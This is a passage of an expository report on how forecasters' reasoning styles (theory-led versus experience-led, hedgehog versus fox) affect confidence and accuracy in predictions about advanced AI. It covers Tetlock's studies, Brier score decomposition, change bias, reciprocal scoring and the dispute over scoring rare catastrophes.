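# Reasoning Styles of Forecasters and Their Effect on Confidence and Accuracy in Predictions About Advanced AI

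## Theory-led and experience-led reasoning

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) share no standard method. Some use theory-led reasoning, which starts from a general theory, such as one about how machines learn or how research speeds up once machines take part in it, and works out what should follow. Others use experience-led reasoning, which starts from what has already happened, such as how fast earlier technologies spread, how long a measured trend has held, or how often similar promises came true.

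Whether forecasters reason from theory or from experience may affect how sure they are, how much change they expect and how often they are right. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected and scored political experts' predictions for two decades, found that experts devoted to a single big theory were overconfident (their probabilities were closer to 0 or 1 than their results justified) and too ready to predict change. In many of the AI predictions that researchers have scored, however, forecasters expected too little change, which complicates his finding.

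### One question answered in both styles

Consider the question whether AI systems will do most of the work of AI research by the end of 2030. A theory-led forecaster might go about it like this, with made-up figures but typical steps. She believes that training by trial and error can make an AI system good at any task whose results a computer can check, and she gives that belief a probability of 0.9. If it is true, she thinks it 0.8 likely that most AI research consists of such tasks, since researchers spend much of their time writing code, running experiments and reading off scores. If both hold, she puts 0.9 on some company having the chips and the money to do the training in time. She multiplies:

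0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648

She should then add the chance that her theory is wrong and the answer is still yes. If she thinks a yes would have a 10% chance were her theory wrong, the total is 0.648 + 0.352 × 0.1, or about 68%. This estimate comes entirely from her account of how learning and research work, and she does not use past cases directly. Overconfidence could enter through the probabilities she gives her premises. If she had given each premise 0.98, as people may do with a theory they have defended for years, the product alone would have been 94%.

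An experience-led forecaster looks for earlier cases in which machines had begun to take over part of a skilled job, such as typesetting, telephone switching or bookkeeping. He counts how many of those cases had machines doing most of the work four years later. Suppose he finds 20 cases and counts 2, which gives him a starting estimate of 10%. He thinks AI tools are spreading faster than most of those machines did, so he raises his estimate to 20%.

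His 20 occasions are a reference class, the set of past cases to which a forecaster compares the present one. The 2 in 20 is the base rate, how often the outcome occurs in that class. Collins points out in *The outside view* that the simplest version of the method uses the average result of the past cases as the forecast, with no further calculation. Forecasters can then adjust from that average, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman illustrates in an extract in McKinsey Quarterly with a guess at a woman's height. If we know only which city she lives in, our best guess is the average height of women there. If we then learn that her son is the starting center of his school basketball team, we guess higher, still starting from that average.

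### Deduction and induction in practice

In logic, a deduction is an argument whose conclusion must be true if its premises are. An induction goes from observed cases to unobserved ones, and its conclusion can be false even if every observation is correct. Forecasters use looser versions of both. A theory-led forecast is largely deductive, though its premises and conclusion have probabilities attached. An experience-led forecast is largely inductive.

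"Largely" matters in both sentences because real forecasts mix the two kinds of reasoning. The theory-led forecaster believes in trial-and-error training partly because she has seen it work, which is induction. Her opponent needed some idea of which causes make cases similar in order to include bookkeeping on his list and leave out, say, the spread of the printing press. (Whether any list of past cases suits AI is a separate dispute.) The two people differ in which part of their reasoning mainly determines the forecast. A fair test is to ask what would change it, since she would revise her 68% if someone refuted a premise and he would revise his 20% if someone showed him thirty more cases.

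Experience-led reasoning also comes in two forms, which can give opposite answers about change. A forecaster can count how often something has happened or extend its recent trend. The Overcoming Bias post *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* describes how Tetlock compared his experts with simple formulas of both types. Some formulas matched their guesses to the frequencies of the recent past, and others extrapolated from the recent history of the particular case. The two methods agree about a country whose borders have not moved in decades, but they may disagree about a technology that has improved every year, because continuing a steep trend is itself a large change. "More of the same" can mean the same level or the same rate of increase, so anyone who claims that past experience is a reason for caution about AI has to specify which.

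### From a Greek fragment to Tetlock's experts

Much of the research on forecasting styles takes the terms "fox" and "hedgehog" from a line by the ancient Greek poet Archilochus: "The fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing." Scholars disagree about what he meant. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin, in *The Hedgehog and the Fox*, allowed that it may simply mean that the hedgehog's one defence beats all the fox's cunning. According to Quirk's article of the same name, Berlin came across the line at a party in Oxford in the 1930s and at once began sorting the great minds of the past into two groups. In 1953 the publisher George Weidenfeld gave the title to Berlin's previously obscure essay on Tolstoy's sense of history and aimed it at general readers.

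Berlin used the hedgehog and the fox to describe whole personalities, and he did not discuss prediction. Hedgehogs, such as Dante and Plato, relate everything to a single central vision, while foxes, such as Shakespeare and Aristotle, pursue many ends, often unrelated and sometimes contradictory. Berlin warned that the division becomes absurd if pressed, and he spent the rest of the essay on Tolstoy, who he proposed was by nature a fox but believed in being a hedgehog. People who likewise value a thinking style they don't have may misreport how they think, which is a problem for studies that measure thinking style by self-report.

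Tetlock applied the image of the hedgehog and the fox to experts. In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the opening chapter of his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the hedgehog works devotedly within one tradition and applies formulaic solutions to ill-defined problems. The fox draws on many traditions and accepts ambiguity and contradiction as inevitable. Dan Gardner and Tetlock, in Cato Unbound's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011), add that hedgehogs were more likely to say "moreover" than "however" and called more things certain or impossible, while foxes were happy to say "maybe". In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock imagined a television producer choosing between two experts on Saudi Arabia. One has a gripping story about why a fundamentalist coup will come within a couple of years. The other weighs the sources of instability against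 the strong forces that keep the country stable, and expects the status quo to continue.

Tetlock's book explicitly links the difference between hedgehogs and foxes to deduction. *Finding the Foxes* (Holthaus, 2022), a master's thesis in international relations, lists six traits by which Tetlock distinguished foxes from hedgehogs, and the first is scepticism about deductive approaches to explanation and prediction. Hedgehogs believe that deep, knowable laws constrain history, and they use those laws to separate possible futures from impossible ones. Foxes find it unclear which law applies when, and how to get from an abstract law to a claim about a real event. Both doubts also apply to AI. A law of diminishing returns to research and a law of self-accelerating research may each hold in some circumstances, but the laws themselves don't establish which one will govern the years to 2030.

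Tetlock used a questionnaire to place his experts on a scale from hedgehog to fox. Holthaus notes that most people are better described as hybrids, which Tetlock called "hedge-foxes" and "fox-hogs".

Hedgehog reasoning is useful in some fields. Tetlock notes in the Barnes & Noble excerpt that science values the hedgehog's tenacity in reducing surface complexity to something simple underneath. The economist John Cochrane went further in his reply to Gardner and Tetlock, which Cato Unbound summarises. He argued that people in an economy react to one another and to theories about the economy, so trying to capture everything leads to confusion, and a few basic principles are the only hope in policy debates. His argument supports using such principles to explain tendencies, other things being equal. It gives less support to using them to estimate the probability of an event by a given date, because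 other things are then rarely equal.

### Four distinctions that come apart

Theory-led reasoners, hedgehogs, people who take the "inside view", and extreme optimists and pessimists are overlapping groups, but the differences between them matter for predictions about AI. Writers on forecasting often treat them as roughly the same.

Theory-led and experience-led forecasters differ in where they get their estimates, while hedgehogs and foxes differ in how many ideas they rely on and how much they trust them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a forecaster plots the share of AI research that AI systems perform and finds 10%, 20% and 30% in three successive years. He extends the line, sees that it crosses 50% in two more years, and answers the 2030 question with 95%. His method is purely inductive, but he is also a hedgehog, because he relies on one trend and has not asked what might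 change it. The same is true of someone who argues from a single historical analogy. According to Holthaus, hedgehogs settle on one analogy, or a few that agree, while foxes collect several and look for the mismatches.

The Overcoming Bias post gives a real example. The blogger admits that he scored weakly hedgehog on a version of the fox–hedgehog test, even though he knew that foxes forecast better. He attributed this to his attraction to a single tool that would simplify messy problems. One candidate he named was the autoregressive distributed lag model, a strongly experience-led statistical method that predicts a quantity from its own past values and those of related quantities.

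A forecaster can also be both theory-led and a fox. She might hold one theory about returns to computing power, another about bottlenecks in organisations and a third about limits on chip production, derive an answer from each and average them. Tetlock's foxes did crudely blend opposing theories to reach a middle position. But the combination may be uncommon. Holthaus turned the six traits into signs to look for in a text, read six essays on international relations and found that the fox-like writers tended to avoid theory altogether. Six essays read by one person are weak evidence, but the finding fits the suspicion that academic training rewards those who apply one theory cleanly.

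The distinction between inside and outside views comes from separate research on planning. The inside view bases a forecast on the causes and details of the case at hand, while the outside view uses how often similar cases turned out a certain way. In the 1993 paper *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique, anchor their predictions on plans and scenarios, and neglect past statistics, which makes them too optimistic.

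Kahneman's best-known illustration is his own team, which was writing a school curriculum and expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One member, Seymour, knew that some comparable teams had given up and the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years. In the McKinsey Quarterly extract, he calls the accuracy of the outside view in this instance a fluke that should not count as evidence for it. He argues instead that, in general, a well-chosen reference class gives a rough idea of where the answer lies and may show that an inside view is not even close.

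Planners do this routinely and call it reference class forecasting, which *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes as placing a project among comparable ones whose actual performance is on record. They have good data to work with. Collins reports that forecasts of demand for rail projects are typically 51% too high, so anyone with a new rail forecast knows at least to adjust it downward.

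The inside view differs from theory-led reasoning. The curriculum team took the inside view, but they reasoned from a plan rather than a grand theory. Someone else might apply a general theory to AI, such as that every technology spreads slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, without looking at any details of AI, and so make little use of the inside view. The man with the ruler is also hard to classify. He reasons from past data, as people taking the outside view do, but all of it comes from the case he is trying to predict and none from other technologies.

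Forecasters of any reasoning style can be optimists or pessimists. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that there are libertarian and socialist hedgehogs, as well as environmental "doomster" hedgehogs who think the apocalypse is near and "boomster" hedgehogs who expect the reverse. Accounts of his study differ slightly on whether outlook affected accuracy. The Long Now Foundation (2007) and Holthaus report that optimists did no better or worse than pessimists, while Overcoming Bias mentions a weak but statistically significant effect. In all of these accounts, outlook mattered less than reasoning style. The terms are also ambiguous when applied to AI, because a person who expects very rapid progress may be the most pessimistic about where it leads.

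### Style, ability and knowledge

A reasoning style is the way someone usually reaches a judgement. It differs from ability, which is how well a person reasons in any style, and from knowledge, which is what they know about the subject. A physicist can be a hedgehog whether brilliant or dull, and someone who knows every published result in machine learning may forecast from a theory of intelligence or from a spreadsheet of past results.

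According to Overcoming Bias, Tetlock's study tested separately for background (education, years of experience, access to classified information), the content of people's beliefs and their style of reasoning. He also had experts answer questions far outside their own fields, so that he could compare forecasts made with and without special knowledge. These distinctions mattered because knowledge of the subject went with better forecasts among foxes and worse ones among hedgehogs. One explanation is that a person who has a favourite theory and knows many facts can always find some that suit it. If something similar holds for AI, technical expertise alone doesn't guarantee a good forecast, but it isn't a reason to distrust one either.

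Theory-led reasoners about AI can be found at both extremes of the debate. One argument for rapid progress starts from the premise that AI systems can learn to do AI research. Better systems would speed up the research that produces their successors, so progress would eventually become faster than any in the historical record. An argument that current methods cannot succeed starts from the premise that systems trained on data only recombine the patterns in it. Original research requires ideas that recombination cannot supply, so current methods will never automate it, regardless of how much computing power is available. Without looking up a base rate, someone who accepts the first argument might answer the 2030 question with 95%, and someone who accepts the second might answer with 2%.

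Experience-led reasoners split in the same way, depending on whether they extend the recent trend in AI capabilities or count the earlier times researchers announced that human-level machines were close. The date someone predicts for advanced AI is therefore a poor guide to how they reasoned, so a survey that collects only dates cannot sort its respondents by reasoning style.

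## How overconfidence and expectation of change are measured

Researchers have to score the forecasts, not just sort forecasters by how they reason, to learn whether one way of reasoning works better. They need separate measures of accuracy, overconfidence, and expecting too much or too little change, because a forecaster can do well on one and badly on another.

### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For yes-or-no questions, it is the average squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave to "yes" and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong gets 1.

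Brier's own version adds the squared errors for both answers, "yes" and "no", and runs from 0 to 2. Mellers, Stone and colleagues, in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, used it to score 743 participants in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence agency sponsored. They give the example of a forecaster who put 75% on an outcome that then occurred:

(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125

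On the 0–1 scale, the same forecast scores 0.0625. For yes-or-no questions, scores on the 0–2 scale are always double those on the 0–1 scale, so the choice of scale doesn't affect rankings. But a score of 0.2 is good on the 0–2 scale, while on the 0–1 scale it is not much better than the score from always forecasting 50%. This report uses the 0–1 scale from here on.

The Brier score is "strictly proper", which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is p and reports q, her expected score is

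p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

She can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if she reports p. If she believes 70% and says 90% to sound decisive, she adds 0.04 to her expected score. A contest that pays only the top few weakens the incentive to report p, because an exaggerated forecast raises her chance of finishing first as well as last.

### Splitting the score into parts

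A single score doesn't reveal what a forecaster did wrong. In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed that it can be split:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, split the Brier score into calibration error, discrimination and uncertainty. They group forecasts by stated probability, with all the 90% forecasts together, all the 10% forecasts together, and so on. Calibration error is the squared gap between a group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened, averaged over the forecasts. Discrimination is the squared gap between each group's share and the base rate for the whole set, averaged in the same way. It is large when a forecaster's high-probability events happen much more often than the low-probability ones. Uncertainty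 is the base rate times one minus the base rate. It depends only on the questions, and it equals the score of someone who always forecasts the base rate.

In an invented example, ten questions ask whether AI systems will pass some threshold, such as a given mark on a test, by the end of next year. Forecaster A has a theory of rapid progress and gives six of the thresholds a 90% chance of being passed and the other four a 10% chance. Forecaster B works from how often AI systems passed such thresholds in earlier years, and gives the same six a 50% chance and the other four a 25% chance.

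Suppose AI systems pass three of the six thresholds and one of the four. A was wrong about four thresholds, three that she expected the systems to pass and one that she didn't. Her squared error is 0.81 on each of those and 0.01 on each of the other six. The total is 3.3, so her average over the ten thresholds, which is her score, is 0.33. B has six squared errors of 0.25, one of 0.5625 and three of 0.0625, so his score is 0.225.

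The base rate is 4 in 10, so the uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for both. Half of the events to which A gave 90% happened, and a quarter of those to which she gave 10%. Her other two terms are therefore

calibration error = 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.5)² + 0.4 × (0.1 − 0.25)² = 0.105

discrimination = 0.6 × (0.5 − 0.4)² + 0.4 × (0.25 − 0.4)² = 0.015

and 0.105 − 0.015 + 0.24 gives back her 0.33. B's stated probabilities match the frequencies exactly, so his calibration error is zero. His discrimination is also 0.015, because he sorted the questions into the same two piles as A did.

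A knew as much as B about which thresholds were more likely, but her probabilities were too extreme. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* explains the terms by imagining a correction to a forecaster's record, in which each stated probability is replaced with the observed frequency of the events given that probability. Calibration error is how much this correction would improve the forecaster's score. Discrimination is how much better the corrected forecasts score than the base rate. A's corrected forecasts are the same as B's, so her calibration error is the difference between their scores, 0.33 − 0.225.

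If theory-led forecasters discriminate well but are badly calibrated, users can keep the ranking of their forecasts and make the probabilities less extreme. If they discriminate poorly, that adjustment will not make the theory any better at distinguishing events that happen from those that don't. A forecaster who answered 40% to all ten questions would have had perfect calibration and no discrimination, but their score of 0.24 would still have beaten A's.

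Researchers can't estimate these terms with much confidence from a short record. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 50% about six independent events will see exactly three of them happen less than a third of the time, and any other result looks like miscalibration. *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* explains that the standard split overestimates calibration error for this reason, and that no split removes the bias completely. Merkle and Hartman add that researchers often have to round forecasts to form the groups, so the terms depend partly on how they round.

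### Expecting too much change or too little

Change bias is the average probability a forecaster gave to change, minus the share of cases in which change occurred. It is positive if the forecaster overpredicted change and negative if they underpredicted it. If passing a threshold counts as change, A's average probability is 0.58 and the share of cases with change is 0.40, so her change bias is +0.18. B's average probability is 0.40, so his change bias is zero.

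Change bias contributes its square to calibration error. For A that is 0.032 out of 0.105. The other 0.073 comes from spreading her forecasts too far apart, with the high ones too high and the low ones too low. Merkle and Hartman call the squared bias "calibration-in-the-large", a term from a different way of splitting the Brier score that the psychologist Frank Yates published in 1982. They point out that it tends to look tiny. An average forecast of 50% for something that happens 40% of the time produces only 0.02, even on the 0–2 scale. Squaring also removes the sign, which is needed to compare reasoning styles.

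Now suppose AI progress turns out faster, so AI systems pass all six of the more likely thresholds and two of the other four. A and B's forecasts are the same as before.

| | A, 4 of 10 passed | B, 4 of 10 passed | A, 8 of 10 passed | B, 8 of 10 passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.33 | 0.225 | 0.17 | 0.275 |
| Calibration error | 0.105 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.175 |
| Discrimination | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
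| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Change bias | +0.18 | 0 | −0.22 | −0.40 |

A now scores much better than B. B was perfectly calibrated in the slower world but has a large calibration error in the faster one, and nearly all of it (0.16 of 0.175) is change bias. The ranking of two forecasters can depend on how much the world changes, even when their forecasts stay the same. Passing one more threshold can reverse the ranking. If AI systems pass one of the four unlikely thresholds, B scores better when they pass four of the other six, and A scores better when they pass five.

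A study that finds bold, theory-led forecasters less accurate in a period when little changed does not show that they would be less accurate in a period of upheaval. Good scores during rapid AI progress do not show that a forecaster's theory is right either, because anyone who gave high probabilities to everything would have done well. Comparing scores from different sets of questions is even riskier because the uncertainty term differs. This is one reason Tetlock adjusted his political experts' scores for question difficulty.

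The second outcome also shows that a forecaster can be overconfident without overpredicting change. A underpredicted change overall, but she was overconfident about the four thresholds she considered unlikely, giving each a 10% chance when half of them were met. Someone who is 99% sure that nothing will happen can also be overconfident.

Calculating change bias requires deciding which answer to each question counts as change. Merkle and Hartman warn that in a tournament with mixed topics, the frequency of "the first answer on the list" is meaningless, because that answer may refer to a coup in one question and a share price in the next. For AI, the sign of the bias can also depend on whether "no change" means the same level or the same rate of increase. A forecaster who gives too little probability to a steady rise continuing has underpredicted change in the level but overpredicted change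 in the rate.

### Ranges for dates and quantities

Many AI forecasts are dates or quantities, such as the year in which a machine will first do some job or the size of the largest training run. A forecaster can answer with a range that she is 90% sure contains the true value. Researchers measure overconfidence by coverage, the share of these ranges that contained the true value. If only 60% of her 90% ranges did, they were too narrow.

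Coverage alone is easy to inflate, since someone who always gave the range "between next year and 2500" would almost never miss. A common remedy is to score each range by its width plus a penalty for missing, with lower scores being better. For a 90% range, the penalty is 20 times the distance by which the truth fell outside, because forecasters then get the best expected score by reporting the range they actually believe. A range ten years wide that misses by two years scores 10 + 40 = 50.

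Economists have the longest records of this kind. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters collects economic predictions along with forecasters' statements of their own uncertainty. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reported on a study of 16,559 forecasts made since 1968. The forecasters were 53% confident on average but correct 23% of the time. When they claimed to be 100% sure, they were right only two-thirds of the time.

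The New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, describes another approach, which compares economists' stated uncertainty with the size of their actual errors. The two were in line at horizons of up to a year, but not beyond. Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024), which covered the same analysis of forecasts from 1982 to 2022, reports that the economists underestimated how far conditions can shift over longer periods. That is worrying for AI timelines, which often run to decades and come from people who get far less feedback than economists do.

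Narrow ranges may not always reflect narrow beliefs. In *Wide of the Mark*, researchers asked people about chance events with known probability distributions, so the correct degree of uncertainty was also known. People spread their probabilities too widely across the possible outcomes, whereas low hit rates would suggest that their beliefs were too narrow. Some of the overconfidence in ranges may therefore come from how people turn beliefs into ranges. If so, comparing one group's ranges with another group's probabilities would confuse the effects of reasoning style with those of question format.

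Scoring forecasts of dates before all of them are settled can also bias the results. Suppose that in 2020 someone gave 2030 to 2070 as her 90% range for some milestone. By 2026, her range can have failed only if the milestone has already arrived. If it hasn't, her forecast is unsettled and isn't counted. A tally of settled forecasts therefore includes milestones that came surprisingly early but omits those that may come surprisingly late, so it exaggerates how often forecasters predicted dates that were too late. A checker can avoid this by working out the probability each forecaster gave to arrival by 2026, then scoring every forecast, settled or not, on whether the milestone had arrived by then.

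### Few outcomes, and related ones

Telling skill from luck takes on the order of 100 separate questions, according to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a post by a participant in the Good Judgment Project. That project, which first identified superforecasters (people selected for top accuracy in earlier tournaments), needed nine months of formal forecasting to collect enough. Even if a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, three or more of ten 90% ranges will miss the true value about 7% of the time, so seven hits out of ten is weak evidence of overconfidence.

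Those figures assume that the outcomes are independent, and AI outcomes rarely are. If a new training method makes AI systems better at mathematics, it may well make them better at programming and science exams in the same year, and everyone who doubted the method will be wrong about all three. If a forecaster answers ten questions and each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the average error is only about as informative as the average from two independent questions (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8).

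The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that participants in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave less than even odds to the results AI systems achieved on four benchmarks. As evidence that forecasters underestimate AI, these four misses may be closer to a single observation, that AI progress in those years was faster than people expected. Adding more forecasters doesn't help much, because they all predict the same four outcomes. Questions from different years and on different subjects, including costs, sales and accidents as well as test results, would help more.

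### Scoring forecasts before the outcome is known

Most questions about advanced AI won't have answers for years, so researchers have looked for other things to score in the meantime, such as whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent. The probability that AI will do most AI research by 2030 can't be higher than the probability that it will by 2035, and the probabilities of "yes" and "no" must add up to 100%. The theory-led forecaster who multiplied her premises and got 68% would be inconsistent if she answered 85% when asked the 2030 question directly.

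Forecasters get worse scores when their probabilities for "yes" and "no" don't add up to 100%. Suppose someone gives 70% to "yes" and, when asked separately, 50% to "no". On the 0–2 Brier scale, they will score 0.34 if the answer is yes and 0.74 if it is no. With 60% and 40%, they would have scored 0.32 or 0.72, which is lower, and so better, in both cases.

Forecasts can be consistent with each other and still all be wrong. A forecaster who derives every answer from one theory will find it easy to be consistent, while someone who looks up a different reference class for each question may find it hard. A consistency test could therefore give theory-led forecasters better scores without showing that they know more about the future.

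In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing people with strong track records into separate teams and rewarding each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. Forecasts can then be scored immediately, even on a question about the next century. They hope that the best way to guess what careful forecasters will say is to study the question carefully.

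Game theory shows when that hope is reasonable. In their illustration, Anna, Bob and Charlie have to say how many people pandemics will kill in the next hundred years, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these outcomes is stable because anyone who gives a different number loses the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one player will always do the work, and expect honest work to lead everyone to the same answer, only the third outcome remains stable.

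Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 online participants, who forecast ten quantities such as vaccinations, the weather and oil prices about four weeks ahead. They offered one group prizes for accuracy on a Brier-type score and another group prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters. A control group could win prizes only through a random draw. On the main measure, the squared distance between a person's middle estimate and the outcome, the two incentive groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.40), and both did better than the control group. On a second measure, which used five points from each person's range of estimates, the group rewarded for matching superforecasters did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy (p = 0.03).

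The study gives some support to the method for middle estimates but provides little evidence about overconfidence. The second measure adds up the squared distances from all five points to the outcome, so a wide range worsens the score even when it accurately reflects the forecaster's uncertainty. In the paper's example, a forecaster gives 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees as her five points for New York's temperature, and the true figure is 75. Her squared errors add up to 1,125. If she had put 80 at all five points, claiming no uncertainty, they would have added up to 125.

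Karger and colleagues discuss several ways the method could fail. Friends on opposite teams could coordinate their answers, though anonymity makes this harder, and lazy forecasters could settle for the obvious number. A forecaster might also hold back something she knows because she doubts that the other team knows it. Karger and colleagues reply that this is unlikely to matter in large teams, because if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. This argument applies to facts, but not to a theory that the other team has heard and rejected.

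A forecaster may also expect her peers to be biased and adjust her answer to match theirs. Karger and colleagues think good track records guard against this. That protection is weak for AI because the track records come from short-run questions, mostly about other subjects. If a whole pool of forecasters expects too little change from AI, its members can predict one another perfectly and all be wrong. The theory-led forecaster who believes 68% earns her reward by answering 10% if she knows that the other team works from base rates and will say about 10%.

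In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) accept that such measures are a "silver standard" compared with the gold standard of real outcomes. They suggest asking the forecaster for both her own forecast and her prediction of the other team's whenever a question will take years to settle. She can then give 68% and 10%. The reciprocal score measures how well she understands people who disagree with her, and her own forecast stays on record until 2030.

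### The dispute over rare catastrophes

The Brier score is almost no help in judging forecasts of improbable disasters, which include some of the most important forecasts about AI. If one person puts the chance of a disaster at 1% a year and another at 0.1%, their scores differ by less than 0.0001 in each year without a disaster. A better scoring rule wouldn't make up for the lack of evidence, since even a century without a disaster would be only about 2.5 times as likely under the second forecast as under the first.

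The writer and former options trader Nassim Taleb has a more basic objection to forecasting tournaments than slow feedback. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) argue that pandemic deaths are "fat-tailed", meaning that a few enormous cases account for most of the total. In such distributions the chance of exceeding a size x falls roughly in proportion to 1/x^α, and a smaller α means a fatter tail. At α = 1.13, a sample would need about 10¹⁴ observations to give an average as reliable as 30 observations from a bell curve. At or below 1, where they place pandemics, the distribution has no finite average to estimate. They concede that the Brier score suits yes-or-no events, such as whether deaths will exceed a million. But they object that risk managers need to know how far above a million deaths could go, and they call the use of forecasting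 tournaments for this purpose a "masquerade".

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that the tournaments never had that purpose. The intelligence agency behind them wanted better answers to questions that would soon be settled, and the organisers chose questions about events that experts gave a 10% to 90% chance. Better forecasts in that range can still make warnings more accurate. On illustrative curves based on tournament data, superforecasters catching half of all real events would raise false alarms in 16% of cases where no event occurred, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters.

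Tetlock and colleagues also objected that, although Taleb and his co-authors admit some claims of catastrophic risk are frivolous, nobody can sort the frivolous from the serious without judging, at least tacitly, how probable each one is. If people refuse to make that judgement, anyone with a frightening enough story can block any technology. This objection seems right, and it applies to AI as much as to the genetically modified crops and particle colliders they mention.

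In their reply, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, put the objection in mathematical form. Let P(K) be the probability that losses exceed a threshold K. The expected loss from events beyond the threshold is

K × P(K) + the integral of P(x) from K to infinity

A tournament can score forecasts of P(K), but the second term may be far larger than the first. Two people might agree that there is a 1% chance of more than a million deaths, while one believes the tail exponent is 3 and the other believes it is 1.1. The first term is 10,000 expected deaths for both, but adding the second brings the totals to 15,000 and 110,000. They would get identical Brier scores on the million-death question even though their estimates of expected deaths differ by a factor of about seven.

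Taleb and his co-authors are right that skill at threshold questions doesn't carry over to predicting the size of disasters, and Tetlock and colleagues are right that the decision to take precautions depends on probabilities. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had tested whether superforecasters are good at estimating tiny probabilities. They expect the benefit of their methods to shrink towards zero as events get rarer, but don't know how fast. For very improbable events they recommend logarithmic scoring, which penalizes a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. If a disaster strikes, forecasters who had said 1% and 0.01% get nearly equal Brier scores, 0.98 and almost 1, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2.

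The mathematical objection has less force for human extinction, because the size of the loss is fixed and people only need to know the probability. It applies in full to AI accidents that could kill anywhere between a hundred people and a hundred million, where a forecaster also has to describe the shape of the tail. Past data are scarcest for the largest losses. Taleb and colleagues recommend studying the process that produces the losses, because damage that multiplies, as an infection does, produces fat tails, while damage that adds up usually doesn't. This reasoning is partly theory-led, and the scoring in a tournament made up of threshold questions doesn't reward it.

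## The long-run study of political experts

The claim that theory-led forecasters are overconfident and expect too much change rests mainly on Tetlock's study of political experts, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), whose second edition (2017) adds a preface on later research. The study grew out of his irritation with political advisers in the 1980s. In a talk, *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (2007), he described how liberals had been sure that Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot and conservatives had been sure that the Soviet Union was permanent. When Mikhail Gorbachev rose to power and the Soviet Union later collapsed, both sides explained away their mistakes. Tetlock therefore had experts state probabilities in advance and scored them against what happened.

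### Experts, questions and benchmarks

Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends. Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* reports that they typically had a doctorate and about 12 years of experience. A typical question offered three outcomes, and the expert divided ten points among them. Experts might predict whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, or whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. In many questions, the middle outcome was therefore the status quo, and the other two were changes in opposite directions.

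Published counts of the forecasts differ by a factor of three. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, count 82,361 forecasts, while Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* gives about 28,000. The larger figure counts probabilities and the smaller one counts answered questions. A question with three outcomes produces three probabilities, and 82,361 divided by three is about 27,450. Some questions had only two outcomes, which brings the number of answers closer to 28,000. On average, each expert gave about 290 probabilities for nearly 100 questions.

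Those questions covered four countries per expert, two inside the expert's field and two outside it (Muehlhauser 2019, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*). In the book, "short-term" means one or two years ahead and "long-term" usually means three to five. A few questions covered much longer periods. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored some of these after 25 years.

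Tetlock compared the experts with other people and with statistical formulas. The people included Berkeley undergraduates and well-informed professionals answering outside their own field, whom he called dilettantes. The best-known comparison is with an imaginary chimpanzee that throws darts at the list of answers, which amounts to giving every outcome the same probability.

The chimp is a harder baseline to beat than it sounds. It assigns a probability of one-third to each of three outcomes, and exactly one of them happens, so it is perfectly calibrated across all outcomes pooled together, though it has no discrimination. Its Brier score, averaged over the three outcomes, is 0.222, and a badly calibrated expert can easily do worse.

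### The fox–hedgehog scale

The book's methodological appendix lists the questionnaire items Tetlock used to place experts on a scale from hedgehog to fox. For one item, experts read a description of Berlin's two types and say which they resemble more. For others, they agree or disagree with a statement. Foxes tend to agree that politics is more like a cloud than a clock, and that they are eager to hear a different opinion even after making up their minds. Hedgehogs tend to agree that it is annoying to listen to someone who can't decide, and that people more often drop good ideas too quickly than cling to bad ones too long.

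These items cover more than theory-led reasoning. The cloud-and-clock item is about whether politics follows general laws, which is close to the difference between deduction and induction, but the item about indecisive people concerns temperament. Someone who derives all her forecasts from one theory but enjoys hearing objections to it could score in the middle of the scale. Tetlock's results therefore apply to a combination of habits, and the scale can't isolate how much of any effect comes from reasoning from a theory.

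### Foxes, hedgehogs and formulas

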